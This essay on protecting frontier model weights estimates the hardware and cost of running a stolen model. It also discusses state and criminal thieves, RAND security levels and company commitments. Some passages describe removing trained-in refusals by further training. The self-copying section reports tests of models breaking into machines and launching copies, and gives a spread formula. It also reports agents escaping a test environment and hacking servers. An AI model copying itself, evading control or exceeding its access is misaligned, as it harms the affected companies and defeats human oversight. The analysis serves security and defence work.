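A model with 8 trillion weights, Lambert's figure, would take up 4 terabytes at 4 bits per weight, which fits on one or two consumer SSDs. If it used the same share of its weights for each token as Kimi K3 does (3.7%), it would need to read about 300 billion weights, or 150 gigabytes, per token.

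The desktop described earlier can run this model by offloading weights to its SSD, which reads 6.8 gigabytes a second. Each token takes 22 seconds if all the active weights are read from the SSD. Keeping some weights in the desktop's 64 gigabytes of memory would avoid reading at most that amount per token, which would cut the time to about 13 seconds at best.

A rented server with eight B200s costs about $50 an hour. Its chips can hold 1.44 terabytes of the weights, so the remaining 2.6 terabytes have to fit in main memory. If the server reads those at roughly 500 gigabytes a second, about as fast as the one that ran DeepSeek-R1, it generates about five tokens a second.

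The table also includes Lambert's 100 H100s, with an assumed speed of 10 to 40 tokens a second. The long run is the earlier example, in which an agent processes 100 million tokens but writes only 340,000 of them.

| Hardware | Speed | 500-token answer | Run of 100 million tokens | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop with one SSD | One token every 13–22 seconds | 2–3 hours | 2–3 months | $150–$270 in electricity |
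| One rented server with eight B200s | About 5 tokens a second | Under 2 minutes | About 21 hours | About $1,000 |
| 100 rented H100s | 10–40 tokens a second | 13–50 seconds | 2.5–9.5 hours | $1,000–$4,000 |

These estimates are rough. Mythos's true size could be quite different, and the times are proportional to the number of active parameters. The estimates also assume that the model still works well at 4 bits and that the machine has room to store its results for the earlier text, which is doubtful for the desktop.

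Even so, almost any organised group could afford the rented machines. The desktop is slow, but it could produce at least 1,400 pages of advice in the six months before an open model caught up. It could complete only two or three long runs in that time, so a thief who wanted to search many programs for flaws would do better to rent.

The thief also has to deal with the model's refusals, which are trained into its weights. Further training can remove them, as Ansari's review noted. This takes far less computation than creating the model but usually more memory than running it, so a group with only a desktop would probably have to rent hardware for this step. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists "stolen or modified model weights" among the ways attackers could cause a catastrophe.

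### States and criminal groups

A state with its own data centres can run a stolen model immediately, so hardware limits only how widely it can use the model. Ord's argument applies best here, because a state that wants millions of copies for research or surveillance has to pay for nearly as much computation as the original company, and it can't use the same chips to train its own models at the same time.

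But a state may have reasons to steal the weights even if it never runs the model on that scale. It can close a gap of several months at once, look for weaknesses in a model that its rivals depend on, or train its own model on the stolen model's answers. RAND points out that states reuse tools and access from earlier operations, so one more theft costs them much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing.

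For a criminal group with one task, the hard part is stealing the weights. A group that can break into a leading AI company can find $1,000 for a server. A lack of hardware limits the group only if it needs the task done quickly and can't rent more, or if it wants to attack thousands of targets at once.

The poorest actors are unlikely to steal the weights, but they benefit if a thief publishes them. RAND cited reports of two such leaks, of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, and judged that at least one of the two was among the best models then available. After such a leak, a hobbyist has the same file as an intelligence agency and is limited only by hardware.

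People without hardware may get more from illicit access to a company's service than from stolen weights. Fortune (2026) describes reports that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. Such users don't need chips, because the model runs on hardware that someone else pays for. An Anthropic spokesperson said the breach stayed within the contractor's systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. A company can cut off this kind of access once it notices, but it can't take back copied weights.

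### Models that copy themselves

A model that copies itself to other computers has to find machines that can run it, and this is where size protects the most.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, published tests in which models broke into vulnerable machines on an isolated network and launched working copies there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, succeeded in 33% of attempts and needed only one A100, an older data-centre chip. A larger Qwen model, with 122 billion weights, succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts. The copies could make further copies.

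Closed models did better, with 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for GPT-5.4. The older Claude Opus 4 had scored only about 5% in May 2025. The closed models have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's, as The Decoder explains. The results therefore measure how well a model can break in and set up a copy, not whether a frontier model could move its own, much larger file.

Import AI (2026) describes another study, in which an agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited 53% of those it found, and then copied itself in 88% of cases using ready-made tools. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37% for the whole process.

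Whether copies spread depends on hardware as well as skill. Suppose each copy tries k machines, a share h of them can run the model, and the model succeeds on a share p of those. Each copy then produces

k × h × p

new copies on average, and the number of copies grows only if this is more than one. Take p = 33%. If one machine in ten can run the small Qwen model, each copy has to try about 30 machines. If only one in 100,000 can run a model with 8 trillion weights at a useful speed, each copy has to try about 300,000. The two hardware shares are invented, but the real ones probably differ at least as much, because a 27-billion-weight model fits on a gaming card at 4 bits.

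The large model's file also takes longer to move. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, its 4 terabytes take about nine hours, while the small Qwen model at 4 bits takes less than two minutes. A copy of the large model could run from an ordinary computer's disk, but at one token every 13 to 22 seconds it would have little chance of reacting in time to people trying to remove it.

A model could also try to rent hardware. At $50 an hour, one server costs about $36,000 a month, which the model would have to earn or steal. UK AISI's RepliBench tests the separate skills that self-copying requires, some of them with simulated payment processors and cloud providers.

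Within an AI company, a model might reach suitable chips without renting anything. In July 2026, OpenAI was investigating how its systems had escaped a testing environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). The agents ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, according to *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026). This access is much less than a working copy of a frontier model, but it suggests that a shortage of hardware won't always keep a model contained.

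Experts outside the project were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about models acting on their own, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

### RAND's security levels

Most discussion of protecting weights uses the five security levels from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated which attackers could use each. It defined each level by the attackers that a system at that level should usually be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

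| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
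| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Purpose-built data centres with one-way data links |

A company whose model would be dangerous in the hands of a criminal group therefore needs at least SL3, however large the model is. SL2 isn't enough, since RAND didn't design it to stop insiders and considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

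A large model is still harder to steal, because a file of several terabytes is hard to copy unnoticed. If hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying 4 terabytes would take 46 days, which gives the company time to notice. A model a tenth as large would take less than five days. The trend towards smaller models that need more inference therefore makes weights easier to steal as well as easier to run.

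Heavy inference also gives a company more places to protect. The weights can stay in one data centre during training, but a popular service needs them on chips at many internet-connected sites. Confidential computing can reduce this exposure by keeping the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. RAND strongly recommends the technique for models that need SL4 or SL5, according to Irregular, a security company that has published a design for such systems with Anthropic.

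### Commitments since 2025

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy explicitly considers theft by small actors. Once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers show that neither use nor theft of the model would make individuals and small teams much more dangerous. Anthropic expects this to require precautions against opportunistic theft, and says it will maintain or improve its existing protections.

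For models that could replace rare experts in designing new weapons, or automate AI research, the policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. Its earlier policy had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, in the company's view, some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since Anthropic might otherwise fall behind.

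This reasoning is stronger when several companies have equally capable models, because a thief can then choose the least secure one. It is weaker when one company is ahead; in the first weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, for example, better security at other companies would have done little to keep that ability from a thief.

Anthropic plans some security work regardless of what others do. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that it chose and started two "moonshot" research projects by April 2026, as part of a plan to look for unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. That June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed a policy that counts the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

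Outside the companies, much of the recent work concerns SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme to reach it, and in May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that these data centres could be built "today using proven technologies", but they would have limited connections, fixed software and strict rules on physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which leaves out the ordinary commercial services where most people use these models.

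*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research ranked possible measures by importance. They put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The two hardware measures protect against every kind of thief. Deterrence may work on a government that fears retaliation, but it would do little about an anonymous group or a file that is already public.

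Companies also have to protect the methods they use to build models. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that security testers used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code in September 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods are harder to contain than weights because a few lines of code or a short conversation can give one away. Someone with a desktop can't do much with a better training method, since they would still need the chips to train a model. But if the method reaches a developer of open models, the desktop's owner could, some months later, download a model trained with it without stealing anything.
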